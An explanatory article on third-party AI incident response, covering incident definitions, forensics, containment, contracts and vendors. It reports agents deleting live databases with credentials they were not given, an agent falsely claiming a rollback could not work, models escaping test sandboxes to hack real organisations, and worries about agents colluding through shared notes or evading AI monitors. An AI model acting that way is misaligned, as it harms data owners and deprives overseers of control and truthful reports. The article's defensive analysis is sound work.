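# The market for third-party AI incident response and its incentives

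## AI incidents and outside responders

Third-party AI incident response is a paid service for organisations that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. When a system causes harm or comes close to it, outside specialists find out what happened, stop it and repair the damage. The service grew out of cybersecurity, where companies have for about two decades bought the same kind of help with break-ins, data theft and ransomware, the malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. Some AI failures fall outside security firms' traditional work because AI systems can cause serious damage without being attacked.

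The developer trains the AI model and usually holds its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The deployer uses the model in its own product or operations. An affected party is harmed by an AI system it neither built nor runs. The responder is an outside firm or body that investigates or contains an incident, or repairs the damage.

Real cases tend to involve several parties. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one from April 2026. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks with software tools, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Anthropic had developed the model, Cursor supplied the coding tool around it, PocketOS deployed the agent, and a cloud company stored the data. Any rental business that lost its bookings would count as an affected party.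 A responder would want records from all four companies, but only one of them would be its client.

### The stages of a response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reference model for incident response from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. The previous edition, from 2012, described response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Incidents were fairly rare then, and teams usually finished responding within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new model treats response as a permanent part of managing risk, with teams sharing lessons as soon as they find them.

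In incident response, an organisation prepares, detects, contains, recovers, and then reports and learns. Robert Saul runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for a workshop in May, he argues that each phase of the older approach needs rethinking when the target of an attack is a model, its training pipeline or an autonomous agent. Preparation is the clearest example, and in the accompanying slides Saul (2026) advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing.

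Detection relies on automatic alarms, but people still catch many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Containment means limiting or stopping the system's harmful activity, up to full shutdown, and it usually has to begin before anyone knows the cause. Forensics, the collection and analysis of evidence to establish what happened and why, can take weeks on an AI system. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, therefore calls for every system to have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use. Recovery may then involve returning a model to an earlier version or clearing an agent's stored memory, as well as restoring files, according to a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group,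 that Hengesbaugh (2026) summarises in *Thought for the week*.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting from incident response, which people often conflate. Reporting is a formal, one-way notice, typically from a company to an authority, after the event. Response is the work of containment and repair in real time, with affected parties involved. Information sharing goes on continuously among developers, researchers and governments. The forum warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The warning is fair, though the forum's own members would bear that duty.

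### What counts as an incident

Broadly defined, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm or comes close to it. Definitions differ on whether near misses count. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that did or could have caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues find the same split across databases and laws. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, while the EU's AI Act ties "serious incident" mainly to harm that has happened. California's SB 53 falls in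 between, since one of its four triggers is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary US guidance on AI incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) offers ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI), which Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes as the term the government now prefers.

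An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and they exist to define the task or preserve human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

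This definition does not require harm. An agent that escapes its limits without damaging anything has still produced a control incident, although the OECD would call the same event a hazard at most. A control near miss is therefore one step further from harm than an ordinary near miss, and a company that agrees to disclose "near misses" needs to know which kind it has agreed to disclose.

The agencies' central distinction, which appears in a footnote, is between control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, and cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. A cybersecurity incident jeopardises the target's confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, or breaks law or security policy. One kind of incident can cause the other, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent that makes payments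 or moves physical machinery without authorisation may cause a control incident outside the cyber domain.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) explains that conventional security reporting assumes an attacker and a victim, and that the victim is the organisation operating the system. AI safety is instead concerned with protecting outsiders from the AI. In an ordinary breach, the victim hires the responder and has good reason to want a full account. The client's position is different in a control incident because it operates the system that caused the problem, and a full account may give an affected party what it needs to sue.

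### Five cases

The definitions are easier to judge against particular events. The last column below is an inference from the skills that each case demands.

| Case | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? | Could a conventional security responder handle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database uninstructed | Yes | Probably, since data became unavailable without authority | The damage, yes; the agent's behaviour, only in part |
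| An attacker hijacks an agent by prompt injection | No | Yes | Largely |
| A hiring model is biased | No | No | Hardly at all |
| A model enters an outside company during a test | Yes, for the developer | Yes, for the company it entered | The outside company's side |
| A criminal uses AI to attack | No | Yes, for the victim | Yes, at the victim |

The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment, used for testing changes, when it had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token for the cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The definition covers implicit limits, so it applies even if no written rule forbade this. A security firm knows how to cancel the token, trace what else it opened and try to recover the data. It is harder to explain why the agent acted as it did and to determine whether it would do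 so again. *Responding to AI Incidents*, a set of slides from the law firm Mayer Brown and the consultancy FTI, warns that the limits on explaining a model's output may prevent anyone from confirming the root cause, and that a system that gives different answers to the same input may not repeat the failure.

If a stranger had planted a line in that file telling the agent to delete the volume, PocketOS would have lost the same data. This would have been prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that an agent reads. The agencies count such an action as instructed, because an adversary directed it, and so do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) places prompt injection under "AI under attack". This is familiar work for a security responder, who has an intruder to trace and a way in to find, but Mayer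 Brown cautions that fixing the cause of one injection does not necessarily prevent the next, and that investigators may struggle to tell malicious activity from an unexpected outcome.

Whether an event is a control incident depends on its cause, but a company must choose whom to call on the first day, before forensics has established that cause. This makes the whole scheme difficult to apply. Mayer Brown points out that the category affects who responds, which plan they follow and which legal duties apply. A company might also prefer to attribute the event to an outside attacker, because that makes a more sympathetic story than an agent with too much access.

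A hiring model that marks down applicants from a protected group falls outside both official categories because it has done its assigned task badly but has not gone beyond it. The phrase "violation of law" in the cybersecurity definition could perhaps cover discrimination, but the examples that Nelson and colleagues give all involve an attacker. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, nonetheless lists bias against job applicants among the AI incidents that companies should plan for, and under the OECD's definition it qualifies once it breaches anti-discrimination law. Responding to such an incident requires statisticians, employment lawyers and people who know how the model was trained. Incidents without an attacker have not been rare. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional, though the count predates today's agents and depends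 on what the press chose to cover, so it does not show the present share.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson recounts. Such an event is a control incident for the developer, even if the model went through a gap left by human error, and an ordinary intrusion for the hacked organisation. That organisation's responder can find and close the entry point by the usual methods, but the developer holds the step-by-step record of what the model did. SANS, a security training organisation, now asks companies in a readiness checklist whether their plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what to request.

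When a criminal directs an AI system against a victim, the AI follows its user's instructions, so nobody has lost control of it in the agencies' sense. Raunak and Cihon still group this with malfunctions as an "AI-induced" incident, because the AI carries out the attack rather than being its target. They therefore divide incidents differently from the October definition. For the victim, the incident is much the same kind as one without AI. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, calls AI in this role a force-multiplier and leaves open what guidance response teams need when only the attacker uses AI. The developer has a separate job, since it can look for the accounts involved and close them.

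### Neighbouring trades

An evaluator tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, normally before release. An auditor checks whether an organisation complies with a standard, a law or its own policy. A public investigator works for the state and may have legal power to demand evidence, which a hired firm lacks. A responder works for a client after something has gone wrong, and often has to act on the system as well as study it.

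One organisation may do several of these jobs. Critics whom Johnson cites complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, both to test models and to respond to incidents. They ask why the companies do not use established incident response firms. The five cases only partly support this complaint. An established firm would bring discipline about evidence and containment, but it would be badly placed to explain a model's behaviour. Mayer Brown similarly says that cyber response skills are an important foundation but that relying on them too much may backfire.

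Software that uses AI to speed up ordinary security work is different from AI incident response, although vendors may sell it under a similar name. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for AI agents, gives the example of Microsoft Security Copilot, which applies language models to the work of security teams. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate and repair hacked machines, lists 52 capabilities. Security Copilot and the agents that SecRespond tests are tools for responders, and the incidents they handle need not involve AI.

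### Contracts and incentives

Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's incident handlers may be on staff, on contract or available when needed, and that many organisations mix these. A retainer is a contract, signed before any incident, that sets a responder's availability, price and terms. An insurer's panel is its list of pre-approved firms whose fees its policies cover. Privilege here means attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, which can keep an investigation's documents from opponents in court. To secure it, a company may have an outside lawyer, called a breach attorney, direct the response.

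Two economic concepts, moral hazard and the principal-agent problem, help explain the outcomes of these contracts. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss, as a deployer might if insurance covered every failure. The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hires another, the agent (here a person or firm, not software), but cannot fully observe the agent's work and does not share all its interests. If an insurer pays the responder, a lawyer directs it and the deployer owns the systems, the responder has three principals, and the affected party is not one of them.

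The terms of such an arrangement strongly affect whether it speeds or delays action. A retainer spares a company from negotiating during a crisis, but each extra approval takes time. Nelson and colleagues want contracts to state whether an outside provider may make operational decisions itself, such as immediately deactivating a service to contain an incident.

Brinsa argues that calling an agent "rogue" does not explain how it got the power to do damage, and that responsibility for the harm will fall on the people who designed its instructions, granted its authority and controlled the evidence. Those people may well work for the client that chose the investigator.

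Of these things, it is hardest for outsiders to observe whether anyone else learns from the failure. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to sort the reactions that news articles reported after AI failures. Of the 6,893 entries they could classify, more than three quarters included a response, such as restricting the system, legal action or denial, that was missing from an existing list of risk controls. They argue that denial holds back feedback that regulators, courts and the public need, though press reports cannot measure how much. An outside responder could in principle pass on lessons even when its client stays silent, because it works for many organisations and, as Nelson and colleagues observe, can use what it sees at one customer to protect the rest. Its contract determines whether it may share even a sanitised account.

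## Investigating, stopping and repairing an AI system from outside

A responder can usually work only on the parts of an AI system that its client can access. Suppose an online shop's support agent can read orders and issue refunds, and over one weekend it refunds 400 orders that nobody complained about. The shop hires a responder on Monday. How much the responder can find out, stop and repair depends heavily on who runs the model and who kept records.

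### Reconstructing what the agent did

The investigation starts with the text the model received. A language model does not retain earlier calls by itself, so the software around it resends everything at each step: the operator's standing instructions, the customer's messages, any retrieved documents, and the results of earlier actions. The responder needs this text exactly as it was on Saturday, because it would contain the evidence if somebody had edited the returns policy on Friday or hidden a command in a customer's email.

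The responder next examines the tool calls, which are structured requests the model sends to other software, for example to issue a refund. The log of these calls contains only what the agent requested, so the responder compares it with the payment company's own records, which the agent cannot edit. The two may differ a good deal, since an agent that can run scripts might make all 400 refunds through a single call.

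Credentials are the keys, tokens and accounts that let software into other systems. The responder has to establish which ones the agent held, which it used, and what else it could have accessed with them. Saul advises companies to catalogue their credentials before an incident, including service accounts and tokens that let one system act for another. With a catalogue, PocketOS might have noticed the stray token that its agent used. Shared accounts make actions harder to trace. If the agent and the shop's staff issue refunds under one login, the payment records don't show which of them issued a particular refund.

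The last items are the model's version and settings, and the version of the surrounding software. Developers sometimes update a model without changing the name customers use, so the same name may refer to different models on Saturday and Monday.

Much of this evidence exists only if the company chose to keep it. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that companies expand their monitoring, including prompt logs, content filters and tool traces. Saul also recommends that they map where data flows and record how each system tends to fail, since a compromised system can appear to behave normally. Without such a baseline, a responder cannot easily tell whether 400 refunds in a weekend is unusual.

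### Why a rerun may come out differently

An investigator of ordinary malicious software can often run it again on a sealed machine and watch what it does. This works less well with a language model. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the software always picks the most likely option, but a hosted model's answers may still vary, because the server handles many customers' requests together and the size of the batch can change how the arithmetic rounds. When two options are almost tied, the rounding decides between them. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

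Small differences grow as an agent works. One changed word can lead it to open a different file, and all its later steps then follow from that file. The agent's environment will also have changed, since the orders now include refunds that were not there on Saturday.

A single rerun shows very little, but many reruns can be informative. The responder can build a copy of the system with a dummy payment service, run the same cases repeatedly and count the failures. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 reruns. The responder needs roughly 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. At a rate just under 1%, an agent with 10,000 conversations a week would still get nearly a hundred wrong.

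Comparisons are more useful than clean runs. If 60 of 300 runs go wrong with Friday's returns policy in place and none do without it, the policy is very probably part of the cause. All of this assumes the copy matches the original conditions, which again depends on the logs.

### The agent's own explanation

After an incident, users may ask the agent why it acted as it did, as Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, did in July 2025. He was building an application with Replit's coding agent and reported on X that it had deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing.

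Lemkin posted the agent's replies, in which it said it had ignored his instructions and had panicked when database queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he later tried one and it worked.

The claim about the rollback was easy to check and proved false, and the claim about panic, though harder to check, is no better founded. When somebody questions a model after the event, it writes a plausible continuation of the conversation, which now includes the deletion and an angry customer. It has no reliable access to the computation that led to the deletion. The model learned to write from human text, and a human programmer might say "I panicked" in the same position.

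Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, because it feeds into the steps that follow, but it can leave out what mattered. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The rate may differ for newer models, and an investigator can't determine it from a single transcript. A responder should treat the agent's account as a lead to check against the logs.

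Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. These repairs dealt with what the agent could reach, so they did not depend on its account of what had happened. Lemkin could publish what appeared on his screen, but Replit ran the service and was far better placed to establish the full sequence of events. Masad promised that the company would conduct its own review.

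### Containing the system

The shop cannot leave the agent running in the meantime. It has four main ways to contain the agent, each more drastic than the last.

The mildest intervention is to narrow the agent's permissions, so that it can still answer customers but needs a person's approval for any refund. CoSAI lists similar measures: disabling tools, reverting to an earlier model, limiting the rate of requests and tightening content filters. These measures keep the business open and suit an agent that is making mistakes within its task. They are much riskier with an agent that has already got around a limit, because it is still running and may look for another way. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to design their controls expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

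Revoking keys is more reliable, because the payment company will then refuse the agent's requests, whatever their wording. But some systems issue temporary tokens that keep working until they expire, even after the main key is revoked, so the responder also has to end open sessions.

Isolation disconnects the agent's machine from the network but leaves it switched on, which preserves the contents of its memory for forensics. The agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network destinations where possible, and a monitored gateway for any access the agent needs. A company that has followed this advice can cut off the agent's network access at a single point.

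Shutdown stops the agent altogether, but it can also destroy evidence, particularly where a company uses temporary machines that disappear after each task. The agencies recommend such machines because they give an agent less chance to leave something behind. That is sensible, but the company then has to store the logs elsewhere so that investigators can still examine them.

Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that existing response frameworks do not adequately cover AI systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. A company that cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than it needs to. The institute proposes judging systems by how well people can see what they do and contain them. Containment can depend on visibility. If the shop's logs on Monday show that only the refund tool misbehaved, the shop can turn that tool off, but if it has no logs, the safe course is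 to close the whole support system.

Stopping the agent may not stop everything it started. An agent can write an ordinary script and schedule it to run every night, and the script will keep running without any model involved. It can also start sub-agents to handle parts of its task, create new accounts and keys, or leave notes in a shared file for a later agent to read. Johnson reports concern that agents under test could use such notes to collaborate in secret. The agencies want developers to identify these possibilities in advance and restrict them, especially any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

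The search is fairly conventional. The responder lists everything created or changed with the agent's credentials since the system was last known to be sound, compares the list with the cloud provider's records, and removes anything that should not be there. A day without suspicious activity afterwards is weak evidence that the system is clean, because a weekly task might not have run yet. SANS asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or only say that they had found no sign of it.

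### Repairing it

A deployer can rewrite the instructions, correct the documents, clear the agent's stored memory, remove tools or choose another model version, all without modifying the model itself. The most dependable repairs are in ordinary software. If the shop's payment system rejects any refund that has no matching complaint, the agent cannot issue one. A sentence in the prompt that forbids such refunds is quicker to add, but the model may not follow it, just as Lemkin's agent did not follow its instructions.

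Retraining a model changes its weights, so only someone who holds the weights can do it, which for most commercial models is the developer. Some developers sell fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies examples and the developer adjusts a separate copy of the model. The customer never receives the weights, and the original model is unchanged for other users.

CoSAI's advice for recovery includes retraining from a trusted baseline, then testing for robustness and bias before the system goes live again. For much of this, a deployer of a hosted model can only send the developer a good report and wait. The developer may have thousands of other customers and may not think the fault justifies a new training run, which can alter behaviour those customers rely on. A responder working for the deployer can therefore seldom promise that the model will not attempt a harmful action, even though it can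 often promise that the action is now impossible in this system.

### The same failure in three systems

The shop might have built its support agent by calling a hosted model over the internet, switching on an AI feature in customer service software it already buys, or running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. The entries below assume ordinary commercial terms, and a contract can widen them.

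| | Hosted model | AI feature in bought software | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the logs? | The shop has its own prompts and tool calls, if it kept them; the developer has the server records | The software vendor; the shop sees what the vendor displays or exports | The shop, if it switched logging on |
| Who can stop the system? | The shop can stop its agent; the developer can withdraw the model | The shop, if there is an off switch, or by cutting access to payments; otherwise the vendor | The shop |
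| Who can preserve the model version? | The developer; the shop can request a dated version while it remains on offer | The vendor or its model supplier; the shop may not know which model it used | The shop, by copying the weights, software and settings |
| Who can fix it? | The shop can change everything around the model; the developer can retrain it | Mainly the vendor; the shop can change settings and permissions | The shop, including the weights, given the skill and computing power |
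| What can the shop's responder deliver? | A good account of the agent's actions, containment and repairs around the model | An account of the damage, partial containment and a list of requests to the vendor | Potentially everything, including tests on an exact copy, but not the original training data |

The situation in the middle column is the hardest for an investigator, and it probably describes many small businesses. The vendor may use a model hosted by another company, so a request for records has to pass through two companies, neither of which hired the responder. Developers also commonly delete customers' prompts after a fixed period, and some customers ask them to store nothing, for privacy. One of the responder's first jobs is therefore to write to every company in the chain and ask it to preserve its records.

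Self-hosting gives the best access to an AI system, but a small shop may be unable to use that access. No developer is monitoring the system for it, and it may never have turned on logging. It is also unlikely to employ the specialists needed to run tests and examine the weights, so it will depend more on the responder it hires.

Many responders now use AI to sort through evidence, some of which is malicious code that their model provider might refuse to handle. SANS asks companies whether they could switch to computing capacity they control if that happened during an incident.

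### The ten US practices

The agencies wrote the October 2026 guidance for developers and evaluators, many of whom will hold the weights and logs themselves, as in the right-hand column. NSA (2026) nonetheless urged every organisation that uses highly capable agents to adopt it. The guidance's ten practices fall into five stages, and most have some counterpart in CoSAI's framework.

| Stage | US practices | Related advice from CoSAI |
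|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build the readiness of the organisation and its staff | List every model in use; settle roles, authority and thresholds for decisions; run exercises |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors | Watch for drift, toxic output, jailbreaks and data leaks; take reports from staff, users and vendors |
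| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Disable tools, roll back the model, isolate systems |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Find the root cause, retrain or patch, replace keys, test before redeployment |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | Coordinate disclosure to affected users; share attackers' techniques anonymously |

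Several of the preparatory measures would make a later investigation easier. The agencies want operators to give agents instructions that state the task's scope and limits. These instructions may restrain the agent, and an investigator can compare them with the agent's actions to decide whether those actions were uninstructed. The agencies also recommend agreed indicators and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and drills that cover everything from detection to reporting. They advise companies to test their controls using both human and AI testers before relying on those controls, but to keep AI testers away from tests where an unintended action could harm a critical system.

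The practice on validating monitors addresses a real weakness. Johnson recounts that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI systems to watch their models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. If a company keeps only what its monitor flagged, an outside investigator will also miss whatever the monitor missed. A second opinion therefore requires the raw logs, even though they are bulky.

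The agencies say companies should also work with independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson describes their task as assessing a company's controls and its monitoring of agent tests. These assessments check readiness but do not by themselves give a company anyone to call in an emergency. It would help if the responder a company called could use the auditor's map of the system.

CoSAI's document deals mainly with attacks on AI systems, while the agencies' document deals mainly with agents that misbehave without an attacker. CoSAI's list of incident types includes biased and harmful outputs, but all six of its detailed sample playbooks cover attacks, such as poisoned training data, prompt injection and false entries planted in an agent's memory. For recovery, CoSAI puts root cause analysis first, whereas the agencies' heading is about verifying and strengthening containment. The agencies'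 approach may be more realistic for control incidents, because it is hard to establish why an agent did something. However, it means a company could strengthen containment and resume work with an agent whose behaviour it still cannot explain.

Neither document settles who should do what when several companies share a system. NIST held a workshop on this and related problems in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the results in November as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future work, including evidence collection, new resources to help model developers prepare, and clearer coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. The division of labour in the shop's case is therefore still unsettled. NIST's slides at the workshop proposed two lines of work, one on attacks against AI and the other on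 misuse and malfunction, with an emphasis in the second on national security and public safety. The 400 unwanted refunds would be a low priority in either, because they involve no attacker and threaten nobody's safety.

### The other side's records

NIST's list of people who need clearer responsibilities omits outsiders harmed by an AI system. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes (2026) similarly argues that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. He co-founded Mitiga, which sells detection and incident response for cloud systems, so he has a commercial interest in victims feeling that they need more help.

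An outside responder may need evidence that only the AI developer holds. Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test and enters a hospital's network. The hospital's responder can see logins, network traffic and changed files, but not what task the agent had, which passwords it collected, what it copied back to the developer's machines or whether another copy is still running. All of that is in the developer's logs. The hospital has no contract with the developer that would give it access, and the developer's lawyers may oppose sharing the logs if they expect a claim.

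The guidance partly addresses this by recommending that companies set up channels through which affected third parties can report incidents and supply information. Its eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties. But the guidance is voluntary, and a channel for incoming reports does not oblige the company to share anything in return, so an outsider with no right to the records gets only what the developer chooses to give.

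A hospital can at least decide beforehand what it would ask for, as SANS recommends for breaches that begin in a vendor's test. A sensible request would cover the times and network addresses involved, every action the agent took on the hospital's systems, the credentials it obtained and any data it took. It would also include confirmation that the developer has stopped the agent and searched for anything it left running. With the step-by-step log, the hospital's responder could check each recorded action against the hospital's systems. Without it, the responder can usually report only that it found no further sign of intrusion, and the hospital may have to rebuild machines that the agent never touched.

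### Who may order a shutdown

An outside responder has no authority to stop a client's system unless the client grants it. Disabling a computer without its owner's permission may break laws against hacking. The organisation that runs the system has to decide who may stop it.

In CoSAI's sample table of roles, the incident commander, who leads the response, is accountable for taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries this out, the legal team advises, and the communications staff are informed. The AI engineer is both responsible and accountable for the technical investigation, which may mean that the people who built the system investigate it. CoSAI tells companies to adapt the table, and a company with an outside responder would do well to change the investigation role first.

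The US agencies want more senior people involved. According to Johnson, they call for shutdown policies that govern when to take a model or a test offline, and for executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project once they know the risks. The same guidance recommends a control policy with planned responses to defined scenarios and automatic enforcement, along with mechanisms to block or terminate an agent's activity rapidly. Both recommendations can be followed if executives approve the rules in advance and decide personally on the cases that the rules do not cover. Having to find an executive before revoking a key could cause serious delays. The threshold should be higher for restarting than for pausing, because a mistaken restart may repeat the incident, while a mistaken pause loses some business.

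A retainer can extend this arrangement to an outside firm. For the shop, the terms might run as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

- If the agent issues more than 20 refunds in an hour without matching complaints, the responder may revoke its payment key at once and then tell the duty manager.
- If the duty manager does not answer within 15 minutes, the responder may isolate the agent.
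- If there are signs that the agent has evaded a limit, the responder may shut it down without waiting.
- Closing the whole support system requires a named executive or deputy.
- Only the shop may restart the agent, after the responder has briefed it on what remains unexplained.

The written permission is useless unless the responder also has an emergency account that can carry out these steps and that the agent cannot reach. Both sides should test the account in a drill, preferably on a weekend. The contract should also protect the responder from claims for lost sales if it acts within the rules and the alarm proves false. Without that protection, the responder will be inclined to phone someone first, even when it has the right to act.

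Such a contract binds only the parties that sign it. The shop can let its responder disconnect a hosted model from the shop's own systems, but it cannot authorise the responder to stop the model at the developer. If the shop bought the AI feature inside other software, it needs a separate promise from the vendor to preserve logs and to switch the feature off when the shop or its responder asks. An affected party can block traffic and cancel its own credentials, but it can only ask others to do more. The largest emergencies exceed the scope of any private contract. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for comprehensive emergency protocols for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. In such a case, the organisation with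 the authority to order a shutdown might no longer be able to carry it out.

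## Who sells and who buys AI incident response

A company that needs help with an AI incident can call six kinds of seller: a security response firm, its cloud provider, an AI security vendor, a forensic consultancy, a law firm or an AI evaluator. None of them covers the whole job. Their websites show what they advertise, but few name an AI case they have worked on. There is no public figure for revenue from AI incident response, or for the fees in any named case.

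### A documented case

The fullest public record of hired incident response concerns Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to a technical report by OpenAI, its models were taking a test of hacking ability in July 2026 when they got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and 13.

Both companies brought in outsiders. OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings and suggest changes to its technology and procedures. In a July 29 update, OpenAI (2026) said the advisers' work also covered the models' actions inside Hugging Face's network and the effects on other companies. METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. OpenAI is a leading developer and had the weights and all the logs, but it still split the work between a security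 firm and evaluators.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions unnamed outside forensic specialists and a report to law enforcement. The company disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI told it where the attack had come from. The Record reported that the company's own security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

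OpenAI's advisers arrived after the damage was done. On June 27, a monitoring tool had flagged agents probing the research network, and OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. An outside responder might have judged the alert differently, but OpenAI would have had to call one about an alert that its own staff considered minor.

### What each kind of seller offers

Security response firms have the most experience with emergencies. They trace intrusions, cut off access and restore systems at any hour. LevelBlue, one such firm, advertises more than 300 specialists and 9,000 investigated incidents, but does not say how many involved AI. Security firms are weaker at explaining a model's behaviour, which is presumably why OpenAI also used METR and Redwood. Security firms also tend to sell security products, so a responder that recommends better monitoring may also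 sell it. CrowdStrike's website, for example, lists its *AI Detection and Response (AIDR)* product beside its incident response service, a retainer, and a service that finds AI tools a client didn't know it had.

The customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) works worldwide and around the clock. It helps with the customer's side of the shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures the underlying cloud and customers secure what they build on it. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) reports that customers often lack prompt logs, model version histories and records of an agent's decisions. It also reports that they improvise containment, which can do more damage than the attacker. For example, killing an agent can corrupt the work of systems that depend on it. Saul bases these claims on his team's experience and gives no figures. A provider's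 team knows its own cloud well, but AWS's main business is selling that cloud, so a customer who suspects a fault on AWS's side needs a second opinion.

AI security vendors are the most varied group. Wise, writing for Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, argues in *AI Incident Response* that most compromises of agents never set off a conventional alert. Mitiga demonstrates software that detects a hijacked agent, suspends its account and revokes its keys during a staged attack, which is easier to stop than a real one. In June 2026, CYGNVS launched a platform for managing AI incidents, as BriefGlance's *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) reports. In *When Your AI Gets Compromised*, a small firm advertises triage within four hours by an incident responder and a machine learning specialist.

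Many of these products are designed for incidents caused by an attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, defines an AI security incident as a compromise through "AI-specific attack vectors", which would exclude the shop's 400 refunds if nobody had tampered with the agent. AE Studio's *AI Incident Response* is closer to what the shop needs. The firm, which also builds AI software, offers to reproduce the failure, search for related ones, fix the cause and add a permanent test. Its promise that the same class of failure "can never quietly return" is too strong, because a test suite covers only the cases someone thought to include, and an agent may fail only once in a thousand runs. AE Studio names no client and gives no price.

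Forensic consultancies establish facts for use in disputes. BRG's *Investigating AI Incidents and Misconduct* (2026) describes examining how a client designed and configured a system, whether it worked as promised, what it produced and whether staff followed the rules. This method suits a biased hiring model better than a runaway agent, because it is thorough but involves little emergency containment. BRG also supplies expert witnesses, so clients can hire it twice over the same incident. It warns that the initial scope of an AI investigation is consistently too narrow. This is plausible because an agent can touch many systems, but a firm that charges for its time also earns more when the scope grows.

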